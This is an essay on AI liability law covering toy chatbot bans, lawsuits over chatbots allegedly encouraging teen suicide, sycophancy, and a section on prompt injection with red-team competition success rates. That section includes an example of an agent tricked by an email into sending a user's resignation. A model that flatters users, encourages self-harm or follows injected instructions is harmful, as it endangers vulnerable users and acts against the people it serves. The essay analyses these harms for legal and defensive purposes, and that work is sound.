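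The new Toy Safety Regulation will require makers to assess the hazards of their toys before sale, including, where relevant, the risks of digital toys to children's mental health. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 but does not apply until 1 August 2030. By then, suppliers will probably have replaced every language model now used in a toy several times.

Makers can check their own toys only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise an outside body has to examine the toy, which may also bring it under the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. No harmonised standard yet covers a toy's conversation. The examiner, like the maker, may therefore not know what the toy has to avoid or how reliably it must do so.

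### California's pause

California is banning toys that include a "companion chatbot" for four years. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 867 on 10 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Nobody may make or sell such a toy until 1 January 2031, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). The bill defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the Assembly passed it by 74 to 1, according to the office of its author, Senator Steve Padilla.

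People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Retailers asked to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, according to *SB 867* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the bill. The final text has no such condition.

Supporters argued that the pause would give experts time to write safety standards. Some of their evidence was overstated. PIRG's California partner says in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867* (2026) that all three toys would tell a child where to find dangerous objects, "including knives and matches". In PIRG's own tests, only Kumma said where to find knives, and Grok gave locations only for plastic bags.

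The ban is easier to enforce than a duty to make toys safe, but its scope is not perfectly clear. To count as a companion chatbot, a system must be able to meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. A maker could argue that this definition excludes a toy with almost no memory, like the Miko 3 that PIRG tested, even though the Miko 3 told researchers where to find matches. The ban also covers toys that have passed every test, which reduces the incentive to improve them.

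In October 2025, two US senators announced the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for all minors, whether in toys or elsewhere. It does not appear to have become law. Consumer advocates were still urging states to ban AI toys in December 2026, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

### A general duty as a backstop

AI toys are a good argument for a general duty of safety. The American toy standard covers noise and sharp edges because toys had injured children in those ways, and it was written before anyone sold a toy bear that could discuss sex. Any list of known hazards will miss some new ones. A general duty applies from the first day of sale, and it would also cover a talking lamp or a toy that falls just outside California's definition.

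The objection is that such a duty gives makers no measurable target. The Civil Justice Association of California complained that even SB 867 lacked "clear, objective standards", and a duty to be "safe" is much vaguer. Nearly everyone agrees that a toy should not help a five-year-old find knives. But PIRG also recorded what the toys said about God and the Bible, because some parents would rather discuss religion with their children themselves. If "mental health" had no agreed limits, a cautious maker might block any subject that could upset a parent, while a careless one could claim to have done enough.

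Regulators can supply part of the target by publishing a list of forbidden content, a set of test conversations and a maximum failure rate. If a toy could fail in no more than 1% of half-hour conversations of a given type, a tester would need about 300 conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the toy met that limit, by the same arithmetic as for the school buses. That is 150 hours of talk, but software can play the child and hold many conversations at once. The maker would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, and the regulator would have to vary the questions so that makers could not train for them.

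This approach is harder to extend to all consumer AI. A toy has a known user and a narrow purpose, while a general chatbot that explains how to light a match is usually working as intended. The EU Regulation may not cover such a chatbot, since it defines a product as an "item" and does not mention software sold by itself. Where it does apply, a general duty seems most useful for letting regulators demand the maker's risk assessment and remove plainly dangerous products.

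Fines are harder to justify when a maker could not have known the standard in advance. Alilo would have trouble claiming ignorance, because PIRG had told it what was wrong with the bunny almost a year before the toy failed again.

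## Chatbots before American courts

An AI teddy bear is plainly a product, but an ordinary chatbot gives its users only words, which American courts have usually refused to treat as products. The publisher of a harmful diet book therefore faces different rules from the maker of a defective ladder. Since 2024, bereaved families have asked courts to apply product liability rules to chatbots such as ChatGPT. No jury appears to have decided one of these cases yet, so most of the facts remain allegations.

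### The American tests for a defect

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, which generally recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked rung on one ladder in a thousand. A design defect makes every copy of the product dangerous. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable risk that isn't obvious.

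Manufacturing defect claims rarely fit chatbots. A model's replies vary by chance, but everyone uses the same model and the variation is part of its design. The families have therefore focused on design and warning claims.

Courts judge designs by the two tests from the Tesla case, and some states, including Florida, use both. One of them, the consumer-expectations test, is based on what ordinary consumers expect. The Raine family, whose case against OpenAI is the best known, relies partly on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test works well for a car that catches fire at a red light, but less well for new technology, because consumers may not know what to expect. Bad publicity could lower the standard, since people who have read about chatbots encouraging delusions may expect chatbots to do so.

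The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. Claimants usually have to show a reasonable alternative design, a change that would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost without making it much less useful. The test resembles the Hand formula, with lost usefulness counted as part of the burden of precaution.

Most of the cases against OpenAI are in California, where the law is more favorable to claimants. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's supreme court allowed claimants to use either test. It also held that once a claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the consumer-expectations test to dangers that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Talking to a chatbot is now an everyday experience, but it doesn't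 teach jurors how the chatbot could have been trained differently.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to decide whether the case could proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true.

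Garcia alleged that Sewell became addicted to the app within a couple of months. A character based on *Game of Thrones* said it loved him and asked him to stay faithful, another had sexual conversations with him, and a third claimed to be a licensed therapist. Sewell withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. His real therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. Moments before he died, he asked the *Game of Thrones* character whether he should "come home" to it, and it encouraged him to.

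Garcia also alleged that the danger was foreseeable. While the founders were at Google, Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot of theirs, citing its safety policies, and Google employees had worried that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Character Technologies nevertheless released an app rated for ages 12 and up.

The company argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Earlier courts had held that the ideas in video games and films are not products, even when they allegedly inspired a killing. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. Judge Conway applied the same distinction, allowing Garcia to bring product claims over defects in the app but not over the ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of any way to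 report or block indecent content, and human mannerisms such as stuttering.

Some faults are harder than others to place on either side of that line. An age check is easy because it works the same way whatever the characters talk about, and so is a character's opinion of death, which is clearly an idea. But a tendency to agree with the user about everything is hard to place, because it appears only in the chatbot's words and yet comes from training. A sensible way to classify such a fault might be to ask whether engineers can test for it without judging any particular opinion. They can test that way whether a chatbot agrees with both sides of the same quarrel, but not whether its view of life is too gloomy.

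Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case because users have a right to receive the characters' words. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had once done for young men who wanted to buy beer. But the company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why words assembled by a language model count as speech. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that they do.

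She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed. She reasoned that the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury tested the allegations and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. By then, Character Technologies had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. That suggests an age limit was feasible, though a 14-year-old may lie about his age.

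### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to harm himself and told him how. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that OpenAI did not intervene. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their argument that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

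OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), Bloomberg Law reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that the company also argued Raine had misused the product.

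The misuse defence seems weak, because makers must design for misuse they can foresee. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, but they don't show how ChatGPT responded the rest of the time.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. More families have sued since, including one in Lebanon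 that lost a 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

Some of the alleged victims were not users. One federal lawsuit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his paranoia. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because of similar proceedings in state court, and the judge refused in April, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not address whether ChatGPT was defective.

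Another plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI replied that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no obligation to alert anyone. The shooting victims were bystanders, like the couple beside the parked Tahoe in the Tesla case, but the harm to them is harder to predict because it depends on what another person decides to do.

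### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like agreement. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, about a week after releasing it. Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who’s Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the update as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

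OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training, which weakened other signals that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

This update cannot have contributed to Adam Raine's death, because OpenAI released it afterwards. It is still good evidence that ordinary training can produce sycophancy and that the developer can reverse it. Lawyers in seven other cases allege that OpenAI released the original GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025).

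Chatbots from companies other than OpenAI also flatter users. In a study published in *Science* in 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving somebody. In their experiments, people who received flattering answers became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, yet they trusted the flattering model more. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figure may not hold for the latest ones.

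Economists who doubt the need for product liability expect well-informed buyers to reward safer products. Buyers are unlikely to do so if they prefer the dangerous version.

### Safeguards in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a helpline at first but gives an answer after many messages that its safeguards should have prevented.

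Long conversations are riskier even if the safeguards stay equally good. Suppose a model handles each message about self-harm properly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. Over 300 messages, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The danger is even greater if the safeguards also weaken. A developer that tests only single messages would miss both problems. Memory can have a similar effect by carrying information from one conversation into the next. The parents of a teenager who died of an overdose allege that GPT-4o used his history of drug use to shape later replies, as eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* reports.

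OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest model stayed more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, but it designed and graded that test itself. PIRG's 2026 tests of AI toys found that filters still became less reliable as conversations went on. In October 2026, Common Sense Media found that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had introduced in August, did not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

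### Redirecting a conversation

The Raines want the court to make ChatGPT end any conversation in which a user discusses methods of self-harm. A gentler alternative is to pause the conversation, show the user how to reach a person who can help, and refuse to return to the dangerous subject. The two designs fare differently under the risk-utility test.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal intent in a given week, or 1,500 in every million. If detection software found 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everybody else, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. Roughly seven in eight interruptions would go to someone who is not in crisis, such as a nurse or a novelist.

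If each mistaken interruption wastes one minute, and that time is worth $20 an hour, the cost for every million users is about $3,300 a week, or $170,000 a year. American transport regulators value preventing one death at around $13 million, so by their measure redirection is worthwhile if it prevents one death a year among 75 million users. About 10,000 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year at the average American rate, so it would need to prevent only about one in 10,000 of those deaths.

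Ending the conversation is harder to justify because it harms people flagged by mistake more and may leave a person in crisis alone. When Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations in August 2025, it told them not to use it if the user might be at imminent risk of self-harm. There seems to be little direct evidence on which response saves more lives.

OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT directed Raine to sources of help many times, which leaves the dispute over whether it went on discussing suicide with him afterwards. A separate program that controls the conversation could prevent ChatGPT from doing so. The program would not depend on the model's judgement, and it could count warning signs across weeks of messages. A tester could check it by simulating a long conversation and seeing whether the program responds to the 300th message as it did to the third.

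Developers can restrict users. OpenAI suspended the account of an alleged stalker in April 2026, and a judge ordered it to keep the account blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI also introduced parental controls and began sending sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. California courts let claimants in strict liability cases cite later improvements like these as evidence of a defect. Most other American courts restrict such evidence, partly because admitting it could discourage companies from fixing their products.

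### Objections to treating chatbots as products

Free speech is probably the most serious legal objection. American courts are deeply suspicious of rules that restrict content, including rules about what a chatbot may discuss. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls Judge Conway's analysis "cursory". FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that delaying an appeal would discourage lawful expression.

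One reply is that software can select or produce content without anybody making an expressive choice. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a California federal judge has refused to treat algorithms that predict what users will find interesting as protected speech. But a chatbot writes whole sentences, which look more like speech than a ranked list of videos does. Claimants would be safer basing their claims on functions such as age checks and crisis detection, which leave adults free to discuss death with a chatbot.

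Platform immunity is a weaker defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that somebody else provides. In September 2026 a judge used it to dismiss, for now, a lawsuit over scam apps in Google's store, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Other companies had made those apps, whereas OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies. The immunity may also not cover a platform's design, even if users provide the content. Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) describes a tentative ruling that California could sue TikTok over addictive features.

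Cause is harder to prove. Some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, so a death after months of conversation does not show that the conversation caused it. Companies also have good reason to examine the rest of the person's life. In similar cases about social media, the two sides have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

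The families can reply that an injury may have several substantial causes, and that crisis safeguards are meant for vulnerable users. Chat records also give a jury far more detail than it usually has about someone's last months, but they cannot show what the person would have done if the chatbot had answered differently. Regulators, unlike juries, may need to know only that a safeguard reduces risk across millions of users.

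Liability could also make developers too cautious. A company pays for deaths that a jury blames on its chatbot but gets no credit for users whom the chatbot talked out of suicide, so it may refuse to discuss distress at all. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that restrictions added for mental health reasons had made ChatGPT less useful to many people without mental health problems. Goldman goes further in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, listing the extinction of the AI industry as one possible result of these cases. The arithmetic above suggests a more moderate outcome, since redirection inconveniences most users very little and the risk-utility test counts lost usefulness against more drastic designs.

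### The state lawsuits

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main accusation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged violence, suicide and paranoia and gave dangerous medical advice. They cite its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to keep them engaged. They also complain about the collection of children's data and AI agents that broke into computer systems.

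OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Fortune notes that many of the alleged incidents may predate ChatGPT for Teens, though the states doubt that the current version is any safer.

The states rely on consumer protection law, so they can largely avoid arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product, and they generally do not need to prove that it caused a particular death. But a deception claim depends on what the company promised, so a developer that promised little might escape liability, as FoloToy might have with its bear.

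The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A settlement could bring such changes sooner. Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to teenagers, agreed in August, included new safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. But those measures bind only Meta, and its competitors can keep their old designs unless someone sues them too.

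### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in Congress would classify all AI systems as products and let victims sue AI companies under federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it as the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can already sue.

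*Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake Andersson, summarizes the main provisions. Developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, and broken express warranties, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects present when the system was deployed.

A claimant could prove a design defect by showing a reasonable alternative design, or by showing that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not expressly define. A court could also infer a defect without identifying it, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. This inference would help claimants when nobody can trace a failure through a model's billions of parameters. It would probably help less in a case like Raine, because suicide ordinarily has other causes.

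Developers would not have to warn about open and obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. A system that broke a safety law would automatically count as having inadequate warnings about the risks that law addresses. A developer's contracts could not take away users' rights under the Act or unreasonably limit the developer's liability.

Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. They could also have to pay in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from the developer. That would help people harmed by a small foreign developer's system. But the definition of a deployer covers people who use AI for personal purposes, so Congress should make clear that ordinary users would not be liable in place of an insolvent developer.

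The US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people could all sue. Individuals would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. States could keep stronger protections if they fit the Act's principles. The Act could not override the First Amendment, so courts would still have to decide which of a chatbot's faults are protected speech.

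The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and does not appear to have advanced since. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and Leake Andersson thought it unclear whether the administration would support the bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Hawley or another senator would then have to reintroduce it without Durbin, who is retiring.

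## Prompt injection in AI assistants

The chatbots in the court cases allegedly did harm through what they told users. An assistant that can open email, browse the web and make payments can also do harm through its actions, and outsiders can sometimes control those actions through prompt injection. In this attack, an outsider hides instructions in material the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them. Developers have known about prompt injection since 2022 but still cannot prevent it completely. Lawmakers and courts therefore have to decide what to require of developers when no fix will fully work.

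### Why there is no complete repair

A language model receives all its input as one stream of text and predicts what text should come next. When an assistant summarises an email, that stream contains the developer's rules, the user's request and the email. Training makes the model likely to obey the user and ignore orders in the email, but its design does not guarantee this. Simon Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that found models cannot reliably tell trusted text from untrusted text, even when labels mark which is which.

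Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection after the language that websites use to query them. A badly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor can type part of a command and have the database run it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as data whatever it contains. An inspector can read the code to check whether the programmer has done this.

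In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which technical director David C explains why prompt injection can't be cured the way SQL injection can. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation, but a language model has no such separation. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it acts with its user's authority and a stranger can always try to misdirect it. Filters and training make attacks less likely to succeed, but they may never eliminate the risk.

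David C therefore advises limiting the damage with ordinary software outside the model, and not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. He also warns that prompt injection may follow the same course as SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them, and safer defaults came only after a decade of break-ins.

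### Two public competitions

Much of the best evidence comes from competitions in which people attack AI agents in simulated settings for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, in 44 scenarios such as getting an agent to disclose private records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% when the attacker talked to the agent directly.

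The researchers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With 10 to 100 attempts per scenario, most models failed in nearly every scenario. More capable models were not consistently more resistant, so a buyer cannot use general ability as a guide to security.

A second competition also required that the attack leave no sign in the agent's final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, which suggests that participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

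These rates do not measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and a real attacker seldom has either advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound, but that holds only for attackers about as skilled as the participants. An automated attacker that OpenAI later ran on a copy of the same competition succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants.

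### Newer models

Gray Swan now repeats the competition with new scenarios, and developers use the collected attacks to test their models. Anthropic replayed 1,130 of them in the safety tests reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 5. The chance was 16.5% against the most resistant model from another company, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna.

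OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% for Astra on a larger set of 1,810 attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0% on that set and 20.0% in Anthropic's test, so Astra's figure is not directly comparable with Opus 5's. Both companies have clearly made progress, though, and Astra's rate is less than a third of Sol's on the same attacks.

A model that resists every attack in a fixed collection can still be vulnerable to new ones, so Anthropic also tests its models against attackers that adapt. In 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each, 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 when it reasoned before acting, compared with 7.03% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Filtering incoming material lowered the rate for Opus 5 to 0.18%. In 129 web browsing scenarios, attackers succeeded in 11 against the model alone and in none when Anthropic also filtered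 what the model read and blocked dangerous actions.

Results in one setting are weak evidence about another. VentureBeat reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but that when it operated a computer through the screen, attackers had a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Researchers also keep finding stronger attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) concludes that even the most robust models tested remain vulnerable, although the researchers had switched off Google's protections outside the model.

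### Why 1% is not small

Anthropic once reported a success rate of about 1% for attacks on its browser extension. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls this "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". That description is fair because the risk grows with repeated attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of at least one success, and sending 100 emails costs almost nothing.

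Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one attack will often resist similar ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The coding tests of Opus 5 show the same pattern. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, compared with about 27 if the successes had been spread evenly.

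When an agent makes its own mistakes, having failures concentrated in a few scenarios means that most runs go well. This is less reassuring for prompt injection, because an attacker can search for a weak scenario and exploit it repeatedly.

An attacker can also send the same message to many people. If a message reaches 100,000 assistants and has a 1% chance of working on each, it will hijack 1,000 of them on average. At the 0.2% that Anthropic measured for a single attempt on Opus 5, the average is still 200. If all the assistants run on the same model, the average is the same, but the actual number might be close to zero or very large, which makes the risk harder to insure.

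### What the developers say

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI used this attack to strengthen Atlas.

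Anthropic has sounded more confident since July. Willison quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that Opus 5 is "very hard to prompt inject successfully", and The Decoder suggested that the company may have solved the problem for browsers in its own software.

"Very hard" seems fair, but "solved" overstates the result. Even if the 129 browsing scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successful attacks would be compatible with attackers succeeding in up to about 2.3% of real scenarios. Anthropic also chose the scenarios and allowed only ten attempts at each. Its results do not contradict David C's point that nobody can guarantee the rate will stay low when attackers change their methods.

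These statements establish that the harm is legally foreseeable, because a developer that has published attack success rates for its own system cannot later claim that it had no reason to expect an attack.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the product law that deals most directly with such weaknesses. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, including the maker's own servers if the product needs them to work. It therefore covers a browser like Atlas. An assistant that exists only as a website may not be covered. An app that uses a model hosted by another company is a difficult case, because the Act covers remote processing only if the app's maker designed it or is responsible for its design.

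Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, when products will have to meet the essential requirements reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025). Security must be appropriate to the risks, the default settings must be secure, and products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Makers must also limit the ways into a product and reduce the impact of a successful attack. A maker that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU AI Act adds a separate cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems.

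The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and apply even to products already on the market. A maker that becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours, then a fuller notice and a final report. Thomas Murray, a risk consultancy, says that under the European Commission's guidance, a maker is "aware" once a quick initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty.

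### Is prompt injection a vulnerability?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Prompt injection seems to fit, and David C repeatedly calls it a class of vulnerability. To be *exploitable*, a vulnerability must also have the potential to be "effectively used by an adversary under practical operational conditions" (as reproduced in Springlex, 2024). An attack that works through an ordinary email would meet this condition, but one that works only if the attacker can see the user's whole conversation might not.

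Every maker knows that language models are open to prompt injection. If that general weakness counts, as it would on a literal reading of the requirement, then after December 2027 nobody could lawfully sell an assistant that reads outside text, and EU legislators can hardly have intended that.

The Act's ban applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the maker's own risk assessment, so a maker could try to avoid it by arguing that it has reduced the danger enough by other means. But this would let each maker decide how much risk is acceptable, at least until a regulator disagreed.

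It would be better to separate the general weakness from particular instances, as security engineers do. They call SQL injection a type of weakness, and an instance of it in one website's login page a vulnerability. Microsoft treated prompt injection this way in June 2025, when it fixed a flaw that let an email make its Copilot assistant leak data and gave the flaw an official vulnerability number. On this reading, a maker may sell an assistant that somebody might one day hijack, unless it knows of a particular attack that works now.

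The maker could still block one wording of an attack and leave many others that work equally well. Waymo's recall raised a similar problem, because the defect could be defined as either a conflict between two rules or passing stopped school buses. Defining the defect by its outcome is safer here too. If the vulnerability is that a stranger's email can make the assistant send out the user's files, blocking a phrase does not cure it. Requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends any file would cure most of it, however the email is worded.

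Makers may also have some time to act. Freshfields explains that the Commission's guidance on known exploitable vulnerabilities calls for weighing the severity of the danger against any good reason for a short delay, such as fixing several problems in one update. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects regulators to look to it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

The duty to report arises only when real attacks occur. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. But a hijacked assistant's reply may show no sign of the attack, so the user has no reason to complain and the maker may never become aware of it. A maker that keeps few records will then have little to report. The Act will require products to record security-related activity only from December 2027, so for the first 15 months of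 the reporting duty, reports will depend on whatever records makers choose to keep.

### Matching the best makers

A regulator that has clearly defined a vulnerability must still decide how much protection a maker must provide. It could require the state of the art, meaning protection close to the best that other makers achieve. This standard is attractive because some models resist prompt injection much better than others. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models that wrote compliance documents from files containing hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the older GPT-4o and between 84% and 90% against three small open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that connects one of the weakest models to its customers' email is taking a risk it could easily have reduced. The standard would also rise as models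 improve, without new legislation.

The state of the art is difficult to measure. As with test conversations for toys, the regulator would have to keep varying its attacks, so a maker's result would depend partly on the skill of that round's attackers. Even a large collection of attacks may be less varied than it looks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

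The best current practice may also be inadequate. In 1932, Judge Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

### Asking before acting

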